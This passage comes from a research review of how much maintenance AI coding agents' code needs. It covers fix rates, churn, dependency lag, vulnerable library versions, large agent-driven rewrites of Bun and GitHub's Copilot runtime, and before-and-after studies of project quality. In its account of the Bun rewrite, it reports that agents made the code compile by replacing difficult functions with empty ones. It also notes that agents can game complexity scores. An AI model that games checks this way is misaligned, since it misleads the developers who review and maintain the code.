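The researchers first collected candidate fixes. These were later pull requests that the dataset labels as fixes, that the project merged within 30 days, and that changed at least one of the same files, not counting lock files, changelogs and similar files. Two changes to the same file can be unrelated, so two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of pull requests and Claude Opus 4.8 classified more than 4,700 others. A fix counted as verified only if it corrected the specific change in the earlier pull request. In a later check of 60 fixes that the model had accepted,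 a person agreed with 54.

Among the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Half of the fixes in those 30 days came within the first week.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over the period that both datasets covered. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, at about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. If each fix takes three hours, that adds about two and a half minutes of work to the average agent merge.

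The agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to merged agent-written code, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. Agents also wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened, making an average of 87.4% of the commits in each one. This average excludes Codex, which rarely signs its commits.

Gaps in the data may have inflated both the 1.62 and the 69.6%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, AIDev. It has 6,618 human pull requests from 818 projects over about six months, or roughly eight per project, which is very few for popular software. Many human-written fixes were probably missing. Their absence would lower the human share of fixes to agent code. It would also lower the measured fix rate for human code, because people wrote 89.1% of the fixes found for that code. The human pull requests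 also stop on 28 June 2025 and the agent ones on 30 July, so the data contain few or no human fixes from the last month. With complete records, the difference between agents and people could shrink or disappear.

The method also misses fixes that came after 30 days, changed only other files, or were part of a pull request with another purpose. These omissions affect both agent and human code, so they make the absolute rates too low but don't clearly bias the comparison between the two.

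### Later edits to agent-created files

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, counted all later commits, whatever their purpose, to 508 files that agents had created and 508 that people had created. Both sets came from the same 100 repositories and the same period, with at most ten files of each kind per repository. The count ran to the end of January 2026, which gave every file at least six months of history.

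In the first month, agent-created files received about half as many commits as human-created ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and the totals for the whole period were fairly close, at 1,543 commits for agent-created files and 1,695 for human-created ones. Edits to agent-created files also changed a smaller share of the file.

The reasons for the edits also differed. New features accounted for 21.8% of commits to agent-created files and 15.1% of commits to human-created ones. Bug fixes accounted for 11.7% (181 commits) and 16.8% (284 commits), respectively. An automatic classifier with a precision of about 78% assigned these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

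People made 83.2% of the later commits to agent-created files and 93.0% of those to human-created files. Agents were therefore more involved in maintaining agent-created files, but still did only a small part of the work.

### Why the two results differ

According to one study, agents mostly fix their own code. According to the other, people do most of the maintenance. Both can be true because the researchers counted different things:

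| | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Sawada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A merged pull request, including edits to old files | A newly created file |
| Maintenance | A later pull request that corrects that specific change | Any later commit to the file |
| Agent sample | 6,774 pull requests from five agents in 891 repositories | 508 files from four agents in 100 repositories, excluding Codex |
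| Dates | 30 days after each merge, up to July 2025 | At least six months after creation, up to January 2026 |
| Main result | The same agent opened 69.6% of verified fixes | People made 83.2% of later commits |

Suppose people and agents make 40 later changes to a set of agent-written files, and five of them are direct fixes in the first month. If agents make four of those fixes and three of the other 35 changes, they make 80% of the fixes but only 17.5% of all the changes. People make the other 82.5%, close to the share Sawada and colleagues found.

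The missing Codex files don't explain the difference between the two results. Excluding Codex would widen it, because the share of fixes by the same agent would rise from 69.6% to about 79%.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* used both ways of counting on one dataset. When it used a design like Sawada and colleagues', people made 88.2% of the later edits. When it counted all follow-up pull requests within 30 days, agents made 25.5% of those that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed the other agents' code. When an agent made a later change, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code.

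Some of the changes that agents make to their own code soon after a merge may complete unfinished work. Devin typically changed its own code 2.8 days after the merge, and in 14 of the 20 cases the researchers read, it was continuing the original task or starting the next in a series. Copilot typically changed its own code six weeks after the merge, and 14 of 20 changes were ordinary maintenance. Many of these examples come from the same few projects, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

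How commits are attributed also affects the result. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by the committer's name, so Claude's work counted as human when a developer committed it under their own name. In the larger dataset, counting co-author lines as well reduced the human share from 87.7% to 83.7%. That change is too small to reverse the result, but this method still misses agents that leave no signature.

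The two studies also seem to disagree about how often agent code needs fixing, which may be partly because they count different things. If an agent breaks an old feature while editing an existing file, the repair can add to the verified fixes in one study, but it isn't in Sawada and colleagues' data because they sampled only new files. Their data does include a bug fix to a new file, even if the original code was fine and a later edit caused the bug.

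The 83% is probably too high for current projects that use agents heavily. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects with sustained agent use from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents made nearly half of all changes to agent-written lines and close to half of the bug fixes. Counting by line gives large rewrites more weight than counting by commit, so this isn't direct evidence of a trend. These shares also don't measure hours. When an agent writes a fix, a person may still have noticed the fault, started the agent and reviewed the result.

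### Churn and the survival of lines

GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, helped popularize the worry that AI code doesn't last. It measures churn by counting lines that developers revert or update within two weeks. Its chief executive, Harding (2024), warned of rising churn in data from 2020 to 2023. Company figures in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) show churn rising from 3.3% of changed lines in 2022 to 5.1% in 2025. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding described churn as having risen "only somewhat" in the latest data.

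These yearly totals combine human and AI work, so they can't show whether the lines developers rewrote came from people or AI, or how much churn would have risen without AI. Comparing heavy AI users with non-users doesn't answer these questions either. In GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy users have nine times the churn of non-users but also 4 to 10 times as much lasting code, so their churn per lasting line is 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. Harding (2026) notes that heavy users are also more often senior engineers or people at startups, who might write and rewrite more code anyway.

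Rahman and colleagues tested the worry more directly by following 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects for at least five months. When every pull request had the same weight, agent lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line had the same weight, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few huge pull requests dominated the result. One contained more than 40% of Devin's lines.

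The team then repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices like this one. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 versions, 19 showed no clear difference, and agent code changed sooner in one. Copilot accounted for most of the advantage. For Devin, 40 of 44 versions showed no clear difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin and human code, so the comparison within projects could have missed differences smaller than roughly threefold.

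Xia and Miller also found no clear difference between agent and human lines in the overall rate of change, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). The ratio varied widely between projects and tended to be higher in those that merged more pull requests without review. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines (5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

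That result depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each commit. When Rahman's team applied a similar design to their own data, the rate of corrections was 32% lower for agent code if keyword rules labelled the commits and 37% higher if language models did. Neither difference was statistically significant. There is some evidence that agent code needs more correction, but much less evidence that it is disposable. If the extra correction is real, it amounts to about 13 more lines corrected per 1,000 over half a year, based on Xia and Miller's figures.

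### What few later edits can mean

If nobody has edited the agent's export code for six months, that may be because it works. When users export invoices every day, the tests cover the edge cases and nobody needs a new column, the lack of edits is good evidence that the code has needed little maintenance.

The button may also go unused. A fault in code that nobody runs leads to no complaints and no fixes. This is a particular risk with agents because they make it easy to build features that few people want. The project avoids repair work on an unused button, but it gains nothing from the button and still has to update any library the button needs.

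Or people may be neglecting the code. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid agent-written files because they find them hard to understand. A developer could add a second export function instead of changing the agent's, or leave known bugs unfixed. And if a developer changes the program's formatting function but misses the agent's copy of it, the copy's history will show no edit even though the copy needed one.

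How often code changes also depends on the kind of file. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, lines in newly created files and in test files changed at a little over half the rate of other lines, and Copilot and similar agents wrote more of both. Adjusting for this didn't remove the agents' apparent advantage, but such adjustments can't show how important each file was to the project.

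Frequent edits are just as ambiguous. Users of a popular export feature ask for new columns and formats, and each addition requires a commit. Telling these cases apart requires information that repositories rarely contain, such as how often the code runs, which bug reports remain open and how long developers spend changing it. A firm could collect this information for its own software. It could also give developers the same small change to make in agent-written and human-written files, including files that nobody has touched for months.

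## Outdated dependencies, upgrades and rewrites

Files that nobody has edited for months can still cause work, because the outside libraries they rely on keep changing. The export button's spreadsheet library, for example, will need updates for as long as the invoicing program uses it. The work becomes harder when the library's developers do any of the following:

- They remove a function. Usually they deprecate it first, which means that it still works but they advise against using it and plan to delete it.
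- They fix a security flaw, but only in the newest version. A project that is several versions behind then has to deal with all the intervening changes in a hurry.
- They abandon the library. Later flaws stay open until the maintainers replace the library or start looking after their own copy.

エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), an upgrade diary on a Japanese engineering blog, lists four things that broke when two small programs moved from version 1.3 to 1.4 of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript. One program used `res.writeHeader()`, which version 1.4 no longer has, and failed until the author switched to `res.writeHead()`. Another function began returning one chunk of data at a time instead of all the data waiting to be read, so only part of it came through. Each repair was a small edit, but the programs had few tests, and the author mostly checked them by running them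 and trying them out.

### Technical lag

Technical lag is the gap between the library versions a program uses and the newest ones available. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) distinguishes time lag from version lag, the difference in version numbers. One way to calculate a program's total time lag is from release dates:

Total lag = Σ (release date of newest version − release date of installed version)

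Suppose the invoicing program uses three libraries in December 2026:

| Library | Installed version | Newest version | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet files | 2.1 (March 2025) | 4.0 (September 2026) | 18 months |
| Dates | 5.3 (May 2026) | 5.4 (November 2026) | 6 months |
| Email | 1.8 (June 2023) | 1.8 (June 2023) | 0 months |

The total is 24 months. If an agent added the spreadsheet library today at version 2.1, the merge would immediately add 18 months of lag to the project.

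Lag doesn't convert directly into hours of work. Updating the date library may take minutes. Updating the spreadsheet library may take longer, because it has gone through two major versions and may have lost functions that the export code calls. The email library has no lag, but it hasn't had a release in over three years, so its developers may have abandoned it. *MALTA* (2026) proposes a measure of lag that accounts for whether anyone still maintains a library.

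Projects had outdated dependencies long before AI coding agents existed. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026) cites a finding that one in four dependencies in npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries, is out of date.

### Deprecated functions

Language models learn from code written over many years, including a lot that predates the latest changes to a library. For example, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels()` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, then deprecated that in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. A model trained on many uses of `torch.lstsq()` may keep writing it. As long as the project's installed version of PyTorch still has the function, the code works and passes every test. When someone upgrades to a version without it, the call fails and needs repair.

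Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often the models of the time called deprecated functions. They collected 145 deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then found real code that used one or the other. They cut off each piece of code just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line.

Most of the completions used neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. Among those that used one of the two, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, depending on the model. The models used it 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code came from a function that had originally contained the deprecated call, compared with 9% to 18% when the surrounding code came from up-to-date code. A model working in an old codebase may therefore add to the project's upgrade work.

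Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Automatically replacing the old function name and then having the model rewrite the rest of the line fixed more than 85% of cases in the open-source models. Adding a note about the replacement to the prompt didn't work well enough.

These results are mostly out of date, because the models were far weaker than today's, wrote a single line, and couldn't run the code or look anything up. An agent that runs the tests may see a deprecation warning and correct the call. But a warning doesn't make a test fail, so an agent that stops when the tests pass can leave the old call in place.

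### Versions in real pull requests

More recently, Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined which libraries agents add to real projects, using 26,760 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, and many of the most common additions were tools for testing or development. The agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies. In earlier research on conversations with chatbots, only about 9% of library discussions mentioned a version, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Specifying a version makes a program's behaviour more predictable, but the version can still be old or unsafe.

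*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in agent and human pull requests, also from AIDev. It checked whether each chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability when the pull request opened.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
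| Share of these with a fixed version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities that dependency changes fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents and people differed modestly in how often they chose a vulnerable version, by about 8 per 1,000 choices. They differed more in how hard their choices were to fix. About 9 per 1,000 of the agents' choices need an upgrade to a new major version, which by convention can break code that uses the library, compared with 2 per 1,000 for people. This could be because agents sometimes picked versions they remembered from older code, but the study didn't test that. If each of these upgrades takes a full working day, the extra work averages a little over three minutes per choice. That excludes any harm from an attack before the upgrade.

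Singla and colleagues warn that the agents and people may have been doing different tasks. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and agent ones fewer than two, which suggests that people were doing more work specifically on dependencies. This could explain much of the difference in how many vulnerabilities they fixed. The vulnerabilities in people's choices were also more often critical (23%, compared with 12% for agents).

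The two studies also differ on how often agents add dependencies. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions, while the percentages that Singla and colleagues report work out to about 24,000 in a somewhat larger set of pull requests from the same dataset. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages, which may explain part of the gap. Twist and Zhang also found additions in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which suggests that their method missed some.

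#### Whether documentation and package tools help

Twist and Zhang suggest that agents specify versions more often than chatbots because they can see the whole project and edit its list of dependencies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. None of these studies measured how much current documentation or package tools help, which would require giving the same agent the same tasks with and without them.

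A team can catch known vulnerabilities by automatically checking dependencies against the public database before merging, instead of relying on the agent to choose safe versions. This check would have flagged all 924 vulnerable versions the agents chose, about 800 of which already had a fixed version available. Switching versions takes the least work when the library is new to the project, because little code depends on it yet. The check wouldn't catch unnecessary libraries or versions that are outdated but safe.

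### Agents that do the upgrades

Agents also update some libraries. Version updates made up 25.5% of the dependency changes in agents' pull requests and 15.8% of those in people's. But when agents updated or removed a dependency, the change fixed a known vulnerability 2.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% for people.

Some companies use agents for upkeep on a much larger scale. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, describe Honk, an agent that makes the same kind of change across Spotify's thousands of repositories. The automated pull requests then became a new bottleneck. Microsoft reports that GitHub's agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months in dotnet/runtime, the core code of the .NET programming platform, and that the team merged 535 of them (61%). The 878 pull requests covered all kinds of work, not just upgrades. Neither example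 shows how many hours of human maintenance the agents saved.

### Two rewrites in 2026

The most extreme form of upkeep is replacing the whole program. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites the programmer Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that rewriting from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. It also lists several large companies that recently announced rewrites. Two of these give some idea of what a rewrite now costs.

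#### Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. At the peak, about 64 agents were running.

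Sumner was the only engineer monitoring the agents. When something went wrong, he generally changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when the agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation. He read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but the final change added about a million lines, and he relied heavily on Bun's own tests. These tests, about 60,000 in all, were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged.

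The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, but says the team would never have done it that way. The cost model therefore compares the rewrite with keeping the Zig version and fixing its bugs one at a time, so the rewrite's value depends on how much better the new version is and how much repair work it avoids.

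By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, partly because of further work after the translation.

The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Bun's Zig code, for example, put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step ran in the developers' debug builds but not for users. The 60,000 tests had missed these faults.

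The 19 regressions are a minimum, because most users got the new version later. Claude Code began using it in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in his copy. But the first stable release came on 20 August, more than three months after the merge (Bun, 2026). *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), the October release notes, lists 166 more fixed issues but does not attribute them to the rewrite.

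Some outsiders are less impressed. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, criticizes the repeated delays and points to more than 5,000 open pull requests. Many of these may be automated drafts, so the number doesn't measure the work waiting for people. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that Sumner's early habit of moving fast led to mediocre engineering. Kelley has a reason to defend Zig, since he created it. But if haste caused some of Bun's bugs, changing the language won't prevent all similar ones.

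#### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in model usage, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The new version ran three to six times as fast in GitHub's standard setup.

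Toub led this project, and his colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, although GitHub promoted it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. The $120,000 therefore leaves out a good deal of human time. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, Toub's 14.5 weeks alone would add about $84,000.

Sumner replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once, whereas GitHub replaced its code in stages and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, checked by automated tests and human review. They average at least 6,000 lines of new Rust each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. It is unclear how many defects have been found since.

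These projects support the argument that repair is becoming cheaper, but they were unusually well suited to agents. The agents could use the old program to see what the new one should do, and Bun had thousands of tests to check that it did. A project with few tests could have agents write some first, based on how the old program behaves. But those tests would preserve some of the old program's mistakes, and even Bun's translation carried over an error from the Zig code that later caused crashes.

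## Project quality before and after agents are adopted

Studies that track individual changes after they are merged don't measure the combined effect of those changes. An agent could write code that rarely needs fixing and still make a program so large and tangled that all later work takes longer. Several researchers have therefore measured whole projects every month, before and after the projects adopted AI tools, and compared them with similar projects that didn't adopt them.

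### How difference-in-differences works

Most active programs get bigger and more complex whatever tools people use. Hua compared Claude models using difference-in-differences, which removes that general growth from the estimate.

Suppose some projects adopt an agent in January and some similar ones don't. Their average cognitive complexity changes as follows:

| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
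| Projects that adopt the agent | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 times |
| Projects that don't | 800 | 960 | 1.2 times |

If the adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached 1,200 by June. They reached 1,500, so the agent's estimated effect is a 25% increase (1,500 / 1,200). The two groups can start at different levels because the method compares only their growth rates.

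This comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the agent (the parallel trends assumption). Suppose the adopters had been about to build a major new version, and their complexity would have grown by 40% anyway. The true effect would then be an increase of about 7% (1,500 / 1,400). Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the agent. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, but that check misses anything that starts in the same month as the tool. This is a real risk, because the start of a big piece of work is a natural time to try a new tool.

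### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects with no such file. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each candidate was to adopt Cursor, based on its age and past activity, including monthly figures for the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

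The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added 281% more lines than expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the gains were 48% and 14.5%. After that, He and colleagues found no significant gain in either.

After projects adopted agents, static-analysis warnings rose by about 30% and cognitive complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high throughout each project's six-month follow-up. The share of duplicated lines didn't clearly change.

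Complexity is totaled across the whole program, while lines added are counted anew each month. One busy month therefore raises complexity for as long as the new code stays, even if everyone stops using Cursor the month after, so a lasting rise doesn't mean that the code kept getting worse.

Many of the extra warnings probably pointed to problems that would do little harm if left unfixed. In a rough count of the adopters' warnings, without a comparison group, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month. Warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7, but security warnings roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.8.

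The quality results also depend on the statistical method. The main method used by He and colleagues pools all the projects and months without Cursor to predict what each adopter would have done without it. When they estimated the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, warnings fell by 10% and complexity by 4%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The upper ends of the 95% intervals implied by those estimates, about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, are below the main estimates. They note that many of the monthly groups were small and that the second method adjusts for fewer later changes in the projects. They still advise caution about the quality results, but the gain in lines added appears with every method.

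### Whether complexity explains the slowdown

He et al. suggest a cycle in which Cursor speeds up coding, the extra code brings technical debt, and the debt slows the project. To test the last step, they modelled how many lines a project adds in the month after a change in its complexity. The model also accounts for the project's earlier output, its size and whether it uses Cursor.

They report that doubling complexity reduces the lines added by 64.5%. But the coefficient in their model is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, which means:

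Lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

Doubling complexity therefore multiplies the lines added by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, a 39% drop. The measured 41% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by 2.84, so a project with both effects would still add about 2.2 times as many lines as before. Complexity would have to reach more than four times its original level to cancel the gain.

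He and colleagues consider a rise that large unlikely. They suggest that developers may also have tried Cursor eagerly, become frustrated with it and used it less. They can't test this, because a configuration file stays in the repository whether or not anyone still uses the tool. Adding fewer lines doesn't always mean working more slowly either, since a developer who spends a month simplifying code may add very few. Complexity may well have slowed these projects somewhat, but it probably isn't the main reason the gain disappeared.

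### Autonomous agents and earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeats the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It includes only projects with at least ten agent pull requests and counts each project as an adopter from the first one. The data run to November 2025.

The projects that adopted agents fall into two groups. In 401 projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave any trace. The other 117 already had configuration files for an AI editor tool such as Copilot or Cursor. Each group had its own comparison projects with the same history of AI editor use.

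| Average change after adopting an agent | Agent came first | Editor tools came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

In projects that adopted an agent before any editor tools, the gain in speed lasted much longer than in the Cursor study. Lines added were still 49% to 109% above the expected level over the following six months. Projects that already had editor tools got only a brief rise in commits.

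Agarwal and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the second group had already gained most of what it could from AI. But the projects in this group were also much busier and more popular, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122. Large projects tend to have stricter review, which could limit how much agent code they merge, whatever tools they used before. The comparison for this group is also less reliable, because it has only 73 comparison projects and the group's complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. Some of the 43% may therefore have come from the editor tools or from something else happening in those projects.

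In these results, something other than complexity must account for most of the difference in output between the two groups. In the agent-first group, complexity was about 49% above the expected level by the fifth month. If the Cursor model's coefficient applies, that should have reduced output by a quarter, but output was still well above normal. In the other group, complexity rose by at most 62%, enough to explain a drop of about 29%, but lines added had fallen by 61% by the sixth month.

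### Total complexity and complexity per line

Suppose the invoicing program has 10,000 lines and a total cognitive complexity of 1,000. After its developers adopt an agent, it grows to 13,000 lines with a total of 1,410. Total complexity has risen by 41%, mostly because there is more code, while complexity per line has risen by only about 8%.

Extra lines of code may be worth maintaining if they give users features they want. A rise in complexity per line is harder to justify because it makes each part of the program harder to follow, although some features require complex code.

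It is uncertain how much of the 41% rise in complexity in the Cursor study came from growth in the amount of code. He and colleagues say their main model adjusts for the number of lines, which suggests that the rise goes beyond growth in size. But using a month-by-month model that also adjusts for size, they attribute only a 9.0% rise in complexity to Cursor itself, and find no significant rise in warnings. They conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. The 9.0% could understate the longer-term effect, because in the month-by-month model one month's complexity carries over into the next.

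A more direct measurement also suggests a modest change. *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared complexity per function in 603 projects that adopted agents and in matched projects that didn't. Cognitive complexity rose by about 11% in Python code, and cyclomatic complexity rose by 3% to 4% across all languages. An agent that splits one long function into five short ones lowers complexity per function but not necessarily complexity per line.

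Xu and colleagues examined whether more complex code would put off newcomers, whom open-source projects need as future maintainers. They found no significant fall in the number of newcomers and no change in how many stayed, even in the groups of projects where complexity per function had risen. This suggests that the code didn't become complex enough to drive people away, though newcomers may have worked more slowly than before.

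### Committed AI instructions

Many teams commit instructions for their AI tools to the repository, such as a `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` file that describes the project's conventions and lists the checks the agent should run. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) re-analysed Agarwal's data to see whether projects with such files did better. Its main comparison is between about 214 projects without committed instructions or settings and 182 with them, all of which had an agent as their first AI tool.

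| Average change after adopting an agent | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The projects with instructions added more code than those without, but their complexity grew only half as much. If the instructions caused this, writing a few pages of them would be one of the easiest ways to reduce later maintenance work.

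Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn that the instructions may not be the cause, because teams that write them may also review more strictly, test more thoroughly or use better models. The method controls for fixed differences between projects, but it can't control for how carefully a team uses agents after adopting them.

This is more of a concern because the researchers classified each project by the files it had in November 2025, at the end of the study. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions, or about seven, had committed any before the month they adopted the agent. The rest added them in that month or later, so in some projects the instructions can't have influenced the agent's early work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that teams may have written instructions because their code was getting worse, in which case the real benefit is larger than it looks. But it could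 also be smaller, if the teams that wrote instructions were the ones already paying attention to quality.

The difference between 53% and 27% could also be due to chance. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and a rough test based on their standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the gap in complexity and about 0.4 for the gap in warnings. These values are approximate because the groups share comparison projects, but the gap is much less certain than either rise on its own.

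The Cursor study by He and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt that instructions or settings files help. It identified adopters by their committed Cursor files, so nearly all of those projects would presumably count as having instructions or settings. Their code complexity still rose by about 41%. The tools and models were older, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from such files.

Experiments are a better way to find out whether instructions change what agents write. In SlopCodeBench, prompts asking for clean code improved the code, though its quality still declined over time. In *Wily*, Shaw and Beheshti used a tool to measure the complexity of agents' code and report it back to the agents. This reduced the growth in complexity by 10% to 27%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. Both experiments suggest that guidance can help, although agents can also game a complexity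 score.

Ordinary instruction files have had mixed effects on the resources agents use. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a 29% lower median running time and 17% fewer output tokens with the files, over 124 pull requests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the files raised computing costs by more than 20% without helping agents complete more tasks. Agents tended to obey the files, which led them to explore and test more, and the paper recommends including only the minimum requirements. Extra testing could save repair work later, but neither experiment followed the code long enough to measure that.

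A trial could settle the question by randomly giving some projects an instruction file before they adopt an agent, then measuring how long the same later changes take in each group.

### Testing and review habits

Agents could also affect a project's quality by changing how people work. A developer who gets used to plausible AI code may stop checking it carefully. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looked for such changes in the records of 669 developers from 103 repositories, before and after they began working with agents.

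Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to approve the change, both among agent users and among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Without this comparison group, agents would have seemed responsible. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the comparison group's change from the agent users' change, so if reviews get 20% shorter in both groups, the estimated effect of agents is zero.

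Developers in the comparison repositories may have used AI privately, or had a chatbot help with their reviews, without leaving a trace. If so, AI could have caused part of the decline in review in both groups, and the method would have subtracted that part as a general trend. The result is evidence against an effect specific to repositories with agents, but it doesn't show that AI has had no effect on review.

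Some habits changed more among the agent users. Their pull request descriptions became 77% longer, and all three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts. More tests are a benefit if they catch later regressions. The longer descriptions are harder to value, since an agent can write several paragraphs in seconds and a reviewer still has to read them.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found little sign that people had stopped discussing each other's code. Review comments per pull request rose from 1.7 to 2.1 after projects adopted AI tools, but the change was not statistically significant. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits, and issues took longer to resolve, but the study found neither a sustained gain in productivity nor a decline in code quality. The developers it surveyed worried more about other people's AI-generated code than about their own.

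## From more code to more released software

Larger and more complex programs could still be worthwhile if users get much more out of them. To find out, researchers have to follow the extra code until a project releases it and people use it. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of production that reaches a later stage. If agents raise the number of pull requests by 20% and the number of finished features by 5%, the pass-through is a quarter. Two large studies from 2026 measured pass-through, one among individual developers on GitHub and the other among firms.

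### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and later return a pull request. It dates the adoption of each tool from a subscription or from the tool's first trace in public code, such as a `CLAUDE.md` file.

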